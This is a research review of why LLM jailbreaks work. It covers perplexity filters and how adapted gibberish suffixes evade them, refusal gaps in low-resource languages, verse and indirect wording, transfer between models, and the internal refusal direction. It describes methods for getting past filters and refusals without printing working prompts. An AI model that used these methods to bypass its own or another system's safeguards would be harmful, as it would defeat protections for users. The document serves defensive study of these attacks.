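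Some very strange text can fall below the threshold. If four of the seven pairs in a stretch each have a probability of one in ten million and the other three each have a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is about 72,000 and the filter blocks the prompt. If only three pairs have the lower probability and four have the higher one, the perplexity is about 14,000 and the stretch passes.

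The filter also scores each token using only the token before it, so a nonsensical sentence can pass if each pair is plausible. Boreiko and colleagues tried counting longer sequences, up to six tokens, but this made the filter worse. Many longer sequences in normal text are missing from the counts, so the threshold had to be higher to avoid blocking that text. Counting pairs also has practical advantages. The filter needs little compute, gives a prompt the same score whatever model it protects, and makes it easy to see which pairs raised the score.

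The researchers tested five attack methods on ten open models, mostly from the Llama and Gemma families, with 300 harmful requests. GCG and a method called PRS search for gibberish suffixes. BEAST builds a more readable suffix from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, while AutoDAN and PAIR use language models to write fluent prompts. An automated judge classified each attack as a success or a failure. Two of the researchers labeled 2,000 replies by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs 92% of the time. It missed 18% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 4% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rates may be somewhat low.

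The average success rates over the ten models were:

| Attack method | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Against unchanged attacks, the results match those from 2023. The filter stopped nearly all the gibberish suffixes but did little against the fluent methods. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to the filter, PRS and GCG kept most of their success. The adapted PRS attack succeeded 82% of the time, more than four times the rate of any method designed to be fluent.

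Newer models did not resist the adapted PRS attack better. It succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, and on 96% against Llama-3.1-8B, released a year later. Gemma-7B was the most resistant of the ten models, at 45%.

The adapted suffixes were much more probable than the originals but still far from normal English. On Llama-2-7B, adapting PRS reduced the median word-pair perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. Llama-2-7B's own perplexity for the suffixes fell from 784,487 to 56,338. The attacker only had to find gibberish whose word pairs were common enough to pass the filter, which is much easier than writing a fluent sentence that also prevents refusal.

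Different thresholds help explain why the two studies of adaptive attackers disagree. Jain and colleagues used a strict threshold that flagged 6% to 9% of everyday instructions, while Boreiko and colleagues used one that flagged about 0.1%. Jain and colleagues also tested only GCG, while Boreiko and colleagues included PRS, which was much stronger than GCG with or without a filter.

Boreiko and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold that 95% of normal text would pass, and the success rate of PRS on Llama-2-7B fell to about 25%. That is a large improvement, but they tested only 50 harmful requests, and a filter that blocks one in twenty stretches of normal text would inconvenience many users. Prompts that the attack produced under strict thresholds also still worked on most of the larger models the researchers tried, though less often on Llama-3.1-405B. The drop to 25% may therefore be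 due as much to Llama-2-7B as to the filter.

A further experiment on the same 50 requests compared three kinds of filter, each set to pass 99.9% of normal text. Without a filter, PRS succeeded 90% of the time on Llama-2-7B. It succeeded 62% of the time when the researchers adapted it to the word-pair filter, and also when they adapted it to a windowed filter that used Llama-2-7B's own perplexity. Every prompt from this last attack also passed a filter on the perplexity of the whole prompt, so the success rate against that filter was 62% too. With 50 requests, sampling error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the exact match is partly luck. But the results show no sign that using the more sophisticated language model made the filter more secure.

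Filtering did increase the median computation for an attack, to about 1.5 times the unfiltered amount with the word-pair filter and about 7 times with the filter based on Llama-2-7B's perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues consider this a false sense of security, since attacks still work with enough computation. Jain and colleagues would count the added computation as a benefit. Their argument is reasonable when each attacker has to run the search, but weaker when attackers share prompts, because reusing a prompt takes almost no computation.

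### Whether attacks need rare word pairs

Boreiko and colleagues concluded that effective attacks exploit rare words, and some of their results support this. On Llama-2-7B, unrestricted PRS suffixes relied heavily on word pairs that never occurred in the trillion tokens. Restricting the search to more common pairs cut its success rate from 82% to 63%, and the stricter threshold cut it much further.

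But most of the adapted PRS suffixes still worked, even though they rarely contained a pair that was absent from the data. Their median word-pair perplexity fell by a factor of more than 300, and their success rate by about a quarter. On Llama-3.1-8B, the restriction lowered the success rate only from 97% to 96%.

The unrestricted search on Llama-3.1-8B had already settled on more common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues infer from the suffixes that Meta may have trained this model against gibberish attacks, but they could not confirm it. If they are right, attackers succeeded nearly every time with somewhat more ordinary gibberish even though safety training had covered gibberish. That would be a problem for the theory that jailbreaks succeed by using text that safety training never covered.

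The lower success on Llama-2-7B is also weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, because any rule that forbids most candidate suffixes makes a search harder, even a rule unrelated to rarity. Boreiko and colleagues did not compare the filter with an equally restrictive rule of that kind, which would be needed to isolate the effect of rarity.

Comparing attack methods doesn't isolate the effect of improbable text either. The methods with the most improbable text were the most successful, but they differed in other ways. PRS, for example, also places the request inside a fixed template of ordinary text, so its lead over the other methods may not come from the suffix alone.

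An experiment by Jain and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that suffixes work because they are unusual. They randomly split some of a prompt's tokens into smaller pieces, which left the text the same but made the token sequence more unusual. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, whereas it should have risen if unusual input were enough to prevent refusal. This suggests that the suffixes depended on particular tokens in a particular order. For requests without a suffix, splitting tokens slightly raised the share that the models answered, from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. Both effects were reversed on Falcon, where the attack's success rate rose from 70% to 78% and the share of requests answered without a suffix fell from 78% to 73%.

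These results suggest that rare word pairs give a search algorithm more ways to find a working suffix, at least on some models, but they don't show that rarity by itself causes a model to comply.

### Later tests

Later work confirms that perplexity filters catch gibberish. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a windowed filter on 13 models and found that the success rates of several suffix attacks fell to nearly zero, while a fluent attack still worked. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested a filter that removed the fifth of prompts with the highest perplexity, and almost all of the removed prompts were gibberish-suffix attacks. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) found that strings made entirely of junk tokens stood out from normal text even more than suffix attacks did.

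The harm a filter prevents is harder to estimate, because reported success rates for the attacks vary widely. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), papers have reported success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%. A filter that blocks every GCG suffix would appear to prevent almost four times as many jailbreaks in one paper as in another. Part of the problem is how researchers define success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging a reply by its opening words, a common shortcut, overstated the attack's success.

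Perplexity filters have also failed against fluent jailbreaks on newer models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) found that a GPT-2 filter left the success of fluent attacks on Qwen2.5-7B unchanged, while a classifier trained to recognize harmful prompts reduced it. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) found that perplexity filtering had virtually no effect on attacks against several models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In the audit reported in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a perplexity detector flagged nothing, not even the successful jailbreaks.

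Adaptive attackers have also continued to succeed. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports that an attack designed to keep perplexity low succeeded about 85% of the time on Llama-3-8B after filtering, compared with 17% for the same attack without that goal. So a filter can still be very effective against attackers who don't try to evade it.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that a prompt's perplexity only weakly predicted whether an attempt would fail, except at values above 100. This counts against the claim that more unusual attempts succeed more often, since the only clear link was between high perplexity and failure. But the evidence comes from one family of attacks, and some prompts with very high perplexity were degenerate, such as a repeated line break.

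Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran the most detailed recent test of windowed perplexity, comparing it with their entropy detector on Llama-2-7B and five other open models, including two from the Qwen2.5 family. Only about a fifth of the attacks came from GCG, and most of the rest came from methods designed to produce more readable suffixes. Even so, the best windowed filter for each model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91. The entropy detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. It was higher than the windowed filter's on four models, including Llama-2-7B, equal on Qwen2.5-7B, and lower on Vicuna-7B.

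The best window length varied by model. It was one token on two models, 10 on three others, and 15 on Llama-2-7B. With a one-token window, the filter relied on the most surprising token in the prompt. Windows of 20 tokens always did worse than the best setting because they mixed parts of the suffix with the ordinary text around it. Someone setting up a filter without knowing which suffixes to expect could easily choose a poor length.

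An experiment by Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggests that the entropy detector's advantage did not come from entropy. When they replaced entropy with surprisal in the detector's running total, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Improbability was therefore still a useful signal for these attacks, but the filters lost much of it by averaging over fixed windows.

On Llama-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1 score, about a third of the windowed filter's alarms and a fifth of the entropy detector's were false. Half the prompts in this test were attacks. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic, so false alarms would make up a far larger share there if the detectors flagged harmless prompts at the same rate. That rate may be lower in real traffic, however, because the test's harmless prompts were matched in perplexity to the fluent attacks, which made them harder than average to classify.

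The entropy detector's advantage also disappeared on an unfamiliar kind of attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using some attack methods and tested it on one they had left out. The entropy detector's average F1 scores were 0.45 to 0.49, and the best windowed filter's were 0.47 to 0.51. These scores are lower partly because attacks made up a smaller share of the test prompts. But this test is closer to real use, because an operator can't set the threshold with attacks that nobody has invented yet.

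## Whether strangeness itself makes a model comply

The perplexity studies could not show whether rare text causes compliance, because they compared attacks that differed in many ways and used models whose safety data outsiders can't inspect. A researcher can avoid both problems by building a small model from scratch and choosing what its safety training leaves out.

### An artificial language with a gap in its safety training

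In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained models of about three million parameters on an artificial language. (They are a different team from the Jain and colleagues who tested perplexity filters.) Each input began with two task tokens, which represent verbs such as "design", followed by 15 to 25 text tokens, which represent the thing to be designed and were generated by random grammar rules. Each task token stood for a fixed substitution that replaced every symbol with another, and the correct answer was the text after both substitutions.

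Whether an instruction was harmful depended on the combination of task and text, as it does in ordinary requests. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. Most task tokens were safe with one of the two kinds of artificial text and unsafe with the other. In safety training, the models learned to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a row of null symbols, the equivalent of a refusal.

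The models learned all twelve of the language's task tokens before safety training, which used only ten. Each of the two omitted tokens had a twin among the ten that stood for exactly the same substitution. An attacker could therefore replace a token used in safety training with its omitted twin without changing the request, and the model would still know how to answer. This is close to an ideal test of mismatched generalization, because the request and the model's ability stay fixed while the coverage of safety training changes.

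The researchers used three methods of safety training, each at two learning rates. On ordinary unsafe inputs, all six models produced the null symbol at least 99.6% of the time. When the input contained a missing token, they followed the instruction with 92% to 100% accuracy.

These figures overstate the contrast because they come from two different scores. The models refused ordinary unsafe instructions almost perfectly on one score, but scored between 5% and 73% on the other, which measures how accurately they carried out those instructions, so the two scores cannot describe the same outputs. It is fairer to compare results on the second score alone. On that score, the model with the strongest safety training rose from 5% on ordinary unsafe inputs to 98.5% on inputs with a missing token, and the model with the weakest rose from 73% to 100%.

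So a gap in safety training can be enough to make a model comply, at least when the model is small and the gap is complete. But an attack that used only familiar tokens did just as well, with accuracy between 93.5% and 100%. It mixed the two kinds of text in one input, so that the same instruction was safe for part of the text and unsafe for the rest. A third attack, which paired a safe task token with an unsafe one, reached only 27% accuracy against the model with the strongest safety training.

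Jain, Lubana and colleagues treat the second and third attacks as cases of competing objectives. But the mixtures also seem to have been absent from safety training, since each training text was of one kind. If so, all three attacks were new to safety training in some way, yet one mostly failed against the best-trained model, so an input's novelty did not determine whether the model refused.

The team also examined how the models processed the attacks. At each layer, they averaged the activations for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs, and then compared a new input x with the two averages:

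τ(x) = (distance from x to the unsafe average) − (distance from x to the safe average)

A positive value means that the model represents the input more like a safe one. Safety training separated safe inputs from unsafe ones, especially in the deeper layers. Successful attacks with a missing token lay close to the safe inputs. The weight changes from safety training strongly affected ordinary unsafe inputs but hardly affected these attacks. Inside the model, text that safety training had never covered therefore resembled an ordinary safe request rather than something strange. The analysis included only attacks that worked, so some resemblance to safe inputs was to be expected.

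The researchers found a similar separation between safe and unsafe requests in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, but nobody can remove a token from those models' safety training because Meta has already finished it. The artificial language is also a harsher test than real languages, because nothing connected a missing token to its twin except that they did the same thing. Large models are trained on translations, dictionaries and bilingual web pages, which give them many more ways to connect a request in Zulu with the same request in English. Refusals should therefore carry over better in large models than in the small ones.

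### Languages that safety training covered thinly

Requests in languages other than English are the best-known natural test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts two early results. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages (those with little digital text), and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw out harmful content, even when the user wasn't trying to attack the model.

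These prompts are ordinary sentences to anyone who speaks the language. But low-resource languages are rare in both pretraining text and safety data, so we can't tell from the early results which kind of rarity matters. High-resource languages other than English provide a partial check, because pretraining covers them well while safety datasets are mostly in English. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, success on GPT-4 in these languages stayed below 15%, so thin safety coverage alone did not produce a rate close to the 79%. It seems that refusals learned mostly in English carry over to other languages the model knows well.

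The gap is smaller and less regular in recent models. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured it with 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered and the share of closely matched harmless requests that it refused.

| Model | Answered, original English | Answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
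| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo behaved as the theory predicts. Qwen was almost equally safe in every language without refusing many harmless requests. Llama was most vulnerable in English, which is hard to attribute to thin safety data because those data usually cover English best. The researchers turned each request into a template and filled in its harmful details anew, so the translated prompts also differed from the originals in wording. Some of the differences between languages may therefore come from the wording.

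The same team also changed the coverage directly by training several open models on harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages, then testing them on held-out requests. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B, from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.3% to 1.4% for Apertus-8B. Olmo also refused 20% of the matched harmless prompts, up from 3%. On the same prompts, Llama's refusals rose by less than a percentage point and Apertus's fell, so these two models had not just learned to refuse more often overall.

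This experiment is the best evidence from real models that broader safety training closes the gap. The evidence is limited because the training and test prompts came from the same template method, so the models may have learned to recognize the style. On a separate multilingual test of toxic output, Llama and Apertus did slightly worse after the training. The models also improved almost as much in languages absent from the new training data as in those it included, so a model evidently doesn't need safety examples in a language to refuse in it.

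Researchers are still working out where in the model safety fails for low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in these languages are only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English, though its evidence is correlational. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that the models' activations do distinguish harmful from harmless requests in these languages, but this doesn't reliably lead to a refusal.

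### Compliance without strange text

Rewording a request in plain English can affect compliance as much as translating it into another language. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness and sampled eight answers to each version from Gemma-4-31B. The model answered 1.9% of the blunt versions at least once, 11.0% of the middle versions and 52.6% of the indirect ones.

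The researchers graded every answer against the original request, because a softer request might ask for something milder that the model is right to answer. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful. So neither gibberish nor a rare language is necessary to get a harmful answer. A gap in safety training could still explain the result, since safety training sets may contain many blunt requests and few indirect ones.

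Refusal also depends on grammar. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused all harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. But it also refused harmless requests most often in these two forms, 25% of the time for commands and 30% for statements. The model had probably learned, in part, to associate these forms with refusing, whatever the request was about.

An attacker may not need to change the text at all. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B in their original wording. With one answer per request, an automated judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, at a common default setting for randomness, it found at least one success for half of the requests. A rough check by hand put the figure at about 42%. The prompts were identical in both tests, so their strangeness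 can't explain the increase, though some of it may be false because judging more answers creates more chances for a mistake.

Changes in style have similar effects. In Icaro Lab's poetry experiment, harmful requests in hand-crafted verse succeeded 62% of the time on average, far more often than requests in prose (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*). *Say It Differently* (2025) found that a fearful, compassionate or curious tone also drew more unsafe answers than neutral wording.

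Several explanations attribute the poetry result to gaps in safety training. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up from the same research program, argues that poetry is abundant in pretraining text but scarce in safety data. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a commentary on the original study, likewise links the effect to styles unlike "instructional prose". Both accounts are plausible, but they rely on assumptions about safety data rather than measurements.

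Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, studied what makes verse effective as a jailbreak. They gave Qwen3-14B about 1,200 harmful requests in both prose and verse, and it gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose versions and 47% of the verse versions. Then, in 30 pairs of prompts, they removed one poetic feature at a time from the verse and added it to the prose. On average, this changed the outcome in about 16% of cases, and no single feature was necessary or sufficient.

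Adding rhyme to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that rhyme was not the cause in any of the seven, because fitting a rhyme had meant replacing words that usually mark a request as harmful. In a separate test, they put such words back into the poems and took them out of the prose. This changed the outcomes consistently, while replacing words with other neutral ones did not.

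The team attributes the effect to both accumulated stylistic irregularities and the loss of explicit harmful vocabulary. Their evidence for the vocabulary explanation is stronger. The poems were also more than three times as long as the prose on average, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to irregular style. If the missing vocabulary explains most of the effect, verse succeeds because it lacks the cues that safety training taught the model to refuse. That failure to generalize doesn't require strange text, and it could equally explain why models answer indirect requests in plain prose.

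### Why jailbreaks work on more than one model

The opposing view holds that gaps in safety training are not the main problem. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) started from the fact that a jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and answered each prompt ten times. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it provided the harmful help. A prompt's strength on a model was its average score, and the prompt counted as a success if its best answer scored at least 0.5.

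To measure how similar two models were, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If A and B are the sets of all such neighbor pairs in the two models:

similarity = (number of pairs in both A and B) / (number of pairs in A or B or both)

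Suppose two models share 60 of their 100 neighbors for every prompt. Together they list 140 different neighbors, so their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. The measure ignores the scale and orientation of the activations, so it can be used to compare models of different sizes. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure has little to do with refusal.

For each pair of models, the researchers computed an AUROC for how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, averaged over both directions. The AUROC tended to rise with the models' similarity. Jailbreaks always transferred well between very similar models, and sometimes between dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. It probably looks somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers chose the layer that best predicted transfer.

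The researchers then made pairs of models more similar. In each of three experiments, they trained one model to imitate the answers that a model from another family gave to harmless prompts, while also training it on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful prompts. In one experiment, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbors rather than 44. In all three experiments, strong jailbreaks for the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. The improvement didn't exactly track the rise in similarity, which the researchers suggest is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

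They conclude from these results that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. The experiments support part of this conclusion. If each jailbreak exploited an accidental gap in one company's safety data, a model would be unlikely to acquire another model's weaknesses by imitating its harmless answers.

But the experiments don't separate the two explanations. How far refusals generalize depends on how a model represents text, so two models with similar representations should fail to generalize on similar inputs. In the artificial language, safety training didn't carry over to the unseen tokens because the model represented those inputs much like safe ones, which fits either explanation. The transfer experiments also didn't measure how far any prompt was from either model's safety data. Testing the inference would require measuring that distance and checking whether jailbreaks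 transfer between similar models even when safety training has covered that kind of prompt.

### More strangeness and worse answers

If strangeness itself caused compliance, stranger prompts should succeed more often, as long as the model can still follow them. The 2023 comparison of high-resource and low-resource languages fits that pattern, but finer comparisons mostly don't. Zhang and colleagues found that one kind of unusual character made a model refuse harmful requests less often, while another kind made other models refuse them more often.

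*How I Aligned Your Model* makes a more careful comparison, between translated requests and localized versions that name real organizations, events or groups from the culture in question. Safety data centered on English are unlikely to mention these. Five of the seven leading models compared on the main test answered fewer localized requests than translated ones. When the surrounding wording was the same, the less familiar details often changed which requests succeeded but had little effect on how many did.

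Verse shows a similar pattern. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's attention patterns, which record how much each new token draws on each earlier one. The classifiers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. For poems, they predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy, and they did little better on prose. Attention patterns were therefore much better at detecting the uncommon form than at predicting which prompts would succeed.

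At the extreme, strangeness hurts the attacker. Text that a model can barely read rarely produces a useful answer, and a judge that looks only for refusals will count the resulting nonsense as a success. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was designed to catch these empty successes. As Nguyen and colleagues describe its scoring, a judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing (c). With r = 1 for a refusal and r = 0 otherwise:

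score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A useless answer gets 1 on both ratings and scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues applied these criteria to translated requests on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They tried four low-resource languages per request and kept the best result. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight attacks they tested. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, it succeeded in four of 150 attempts (2.7%), the lowest rate of the eight. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they read, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

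This result shows that an apparent language gap in a small model can consist almost entirely of confused answers, though it doesn't refute the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4, a far more capable model. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly warns that tests in languages a model handles poorly often mix up unsafe answers with basic failures of grammar. The exact figure of 2.7% is uncertain because the automated judge in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had not been validated for this use, but the translated-back answers are clearly failures.

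Angell and colleagues cite *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that jailbreaks can substantially reduce a model's abilities, so the loss of quality isn't limited to rare languages. Automated judges can miss such failures. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* compared them with human raters and found that they could overstate attack success rates by up to 213%.

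As models improve, they can read more of the unusual text an attacker might use. GPT-4 reads Base64 better than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, and models may improve at rare languages too. But better understanding should also help refusals carry over to such text, so a more capable model is not necessarily easier to attack this way.

### What the text is unusual compared with

Of the four standards for what counts as unusual, the safety-training data fit these results best. An attack doesn't have to be rare in pretraining to succeed, since the missing tokens in the artificial language were common there, as are verse and indirect questions. A service's normal traffic can't directly affect whether a model complies, because the same model gives the same kinds of answers to a bank's customers and to a programmer. An attack also doesn't have to look unusual in the model's activations, since the successful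 attacks in the artificial language resembled safe inputs.

Distance from the safety data still explains the evidence only loosely. Refusals carried over to languages that the new training left out, so a language can be absent from the safety data without being far from them. The relevant distance has to be the one in the model's representations, which depends on pretraining. This is probably why low-resource languages were so much more vulnerable than high-resource ones in 2023, although safety data covered both thinly. Coverage also doesn't explain some cases, such as Llama's higher compliance in English and the attacks that succeeded by repeating an unchanged request.

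The reasoning can also be circular. When the safety data are secret, anyone can say of a successful jailbreak that the data must have missed it. Experiments in which researchers controlled the training avoid this problem, but there are few of them. They support the claim that a gap in what safety training covered can cause a model to comply, whether or not the text would look odd to a reader. This is a narrower causal claim than the popular theory makes.

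A perplexity filter scores how unlikely a prompt is under a model of general text. It usually does this without any information about what the protected model learned to refuse, so it doesn't measure that gap.

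## What happens to refusal inside the model

If safety training never covered a kind of text, a harmful request written that way could get past refusal in several ways. The text might put the model in a state that ordinary prompts don't produce, where refusal no longer works reliably. The model might misclassify the request as harmless. Or it might represent the request as harmful while something in the prompt suppresses the refusal. All of these end in the same harmful answer, but they should leave different traces in the model's activations.

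In the artificial-language experiment, attacks that used a gap in safety training put the model in an internal state similar to the one safe inputs produce. This suggests that the model misread the attacks as safe, whereas the popular theory that strange text escapes refusal predicts an unfamiliar state. Studies of real chat models have found both misreading and suppression of refusal, depending on the attack.

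### Estimating the refusal direction

Chat software places each user's message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message to mark where the reply begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activations at these tokens while it processed 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They then subtracted one average from the other:

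r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

The vector r points from the typical harmless instruction toward the typical harmful one. To measure how strongly a prompt expresses this direction, researchers often use cosine similarity, which compares r with the prompt's activation x:

similarity = (x · r) / (|x| |r|)

The dot means multiply the matching numbers and add the results, and the bars mean a vector's length. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0). A prompt with the activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 12/20, or 0.6, and one with the activation (0, 5) has a similarity of zero. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

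A difference between averages doesn't show that the direction affects refusal, so Arditi and colleagues tested this by manipulating the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction to the models' activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they blocked the direction, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer, and scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed.

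These experiments did not change the prompt text, so refusal can fail without unusual input. They don't explain how a prompt could have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as proof that such a direction exists rather than a careful study of how best to find it, and they warn that their findings may not generalize to larger proprietary models.

Refusal may also depend on more than a single direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse through several directions, each able to produce refusals without the earlier ones. Jailbreak prompts weakened the first five by 10% to 58% but did not suppress all of them.

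### Optimised suffixes compared with random ones

Gibberish suffixes do not seem to prevent refusal just by being strange, since random gibberish does not have the same effect inside the model. Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused, each unchanged, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with the random suffix. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

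The random suffixes were presumably about as improbable as the optimised one, though Arditi and colleagues did not report perplexities. If so, the difference must come from the particular tokens that the search selected. This agrees with the earlier finding that splitting a suffix's tokens into smaller pieces, which made the input stranger, weakened most attacks. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one small model and one optimised suffix.

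Arditi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention is divided into units called heads, and they examined the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the harmful instruction. With the optimised suffix added, they drew mostly on the suffix and contributed much less to refusal.

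A larger study by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, supports this account. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B with GCG and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens just before the answer in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly every attack failed. Blocking the flow to other parts of the text stopped the attack only occasionally.

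To compare suffixes, they measured how much of the information arriving at the last template token came from each part of the prompt. If a is the suffix's contribution and t is the total from all earlier tokens:

dominance = (a · t) / |t|²

If a suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the prompt accounts for the other 0.25.

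Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 30 harmful instructions with six kinds of suffix, including GCG suffixes, random characters or words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a human-written jailbreak. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the others and greatly reduced the contribution of the harmful instruction. Random text did not have this effect, so unusual input alone does not explain the reduction.

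Differences among the GCG suffixes are even harder to attribute to strangeness, because all of the suffixes were gibberish. The best worked on 20% to 60% of the instructions, while many worked on only a few percent. Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was strongest (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly). The pattern also appeared among only the prompts that the model had refused, so dominance wasn't merely a consequence of success.

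Reducing the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text also weakened the attacks. On a set of difficult GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, to 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general quality fell by only about one or two percentage points. These results are good evidence that dominance contributes to the attacks' success rather than just accompanying it. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained, and the study did not test whether fluent jailbreaks work the same way.

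### Whether the model still represents the harm

Weak activation along the refusal direction can mean that the model represented the request as harmless, or that it represented the harm but didn't refuse. Detectors built on this direction, such as the one in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), can use the weak activation in either case, but explaining jailbreaks requires distinguishing the two.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found evidence that many jailbreaks make the model represent a request as less harmful. They studied seven chat models, 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, from role-play to optimised suffixes. For each type that worked, they averaged the change in activations from the plain request to the jailbreak version. They also estimated a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared most of their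 words and sentence structure.

The main comparison used the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. In three of them, successful jailbreaks shifted the model's internal representation partly away from harmfulness. But the jailbreaks that lowered represented harmfulness more were not clearly more effective. If jailbreaks worked only by making the model misread harmful requests as harmless, a larger drop should usually mean more success.

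The changes caused by different jailbreaks were also similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. When the researchers subtracted the change typical of one jailbreak from the model's activations, the model began refusing many requests that had succeeded with other jailbreaks. This worked even when the subtracted change came from gibberish suffixes. Subtracting a random vector of the same length did much less, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the improvement.

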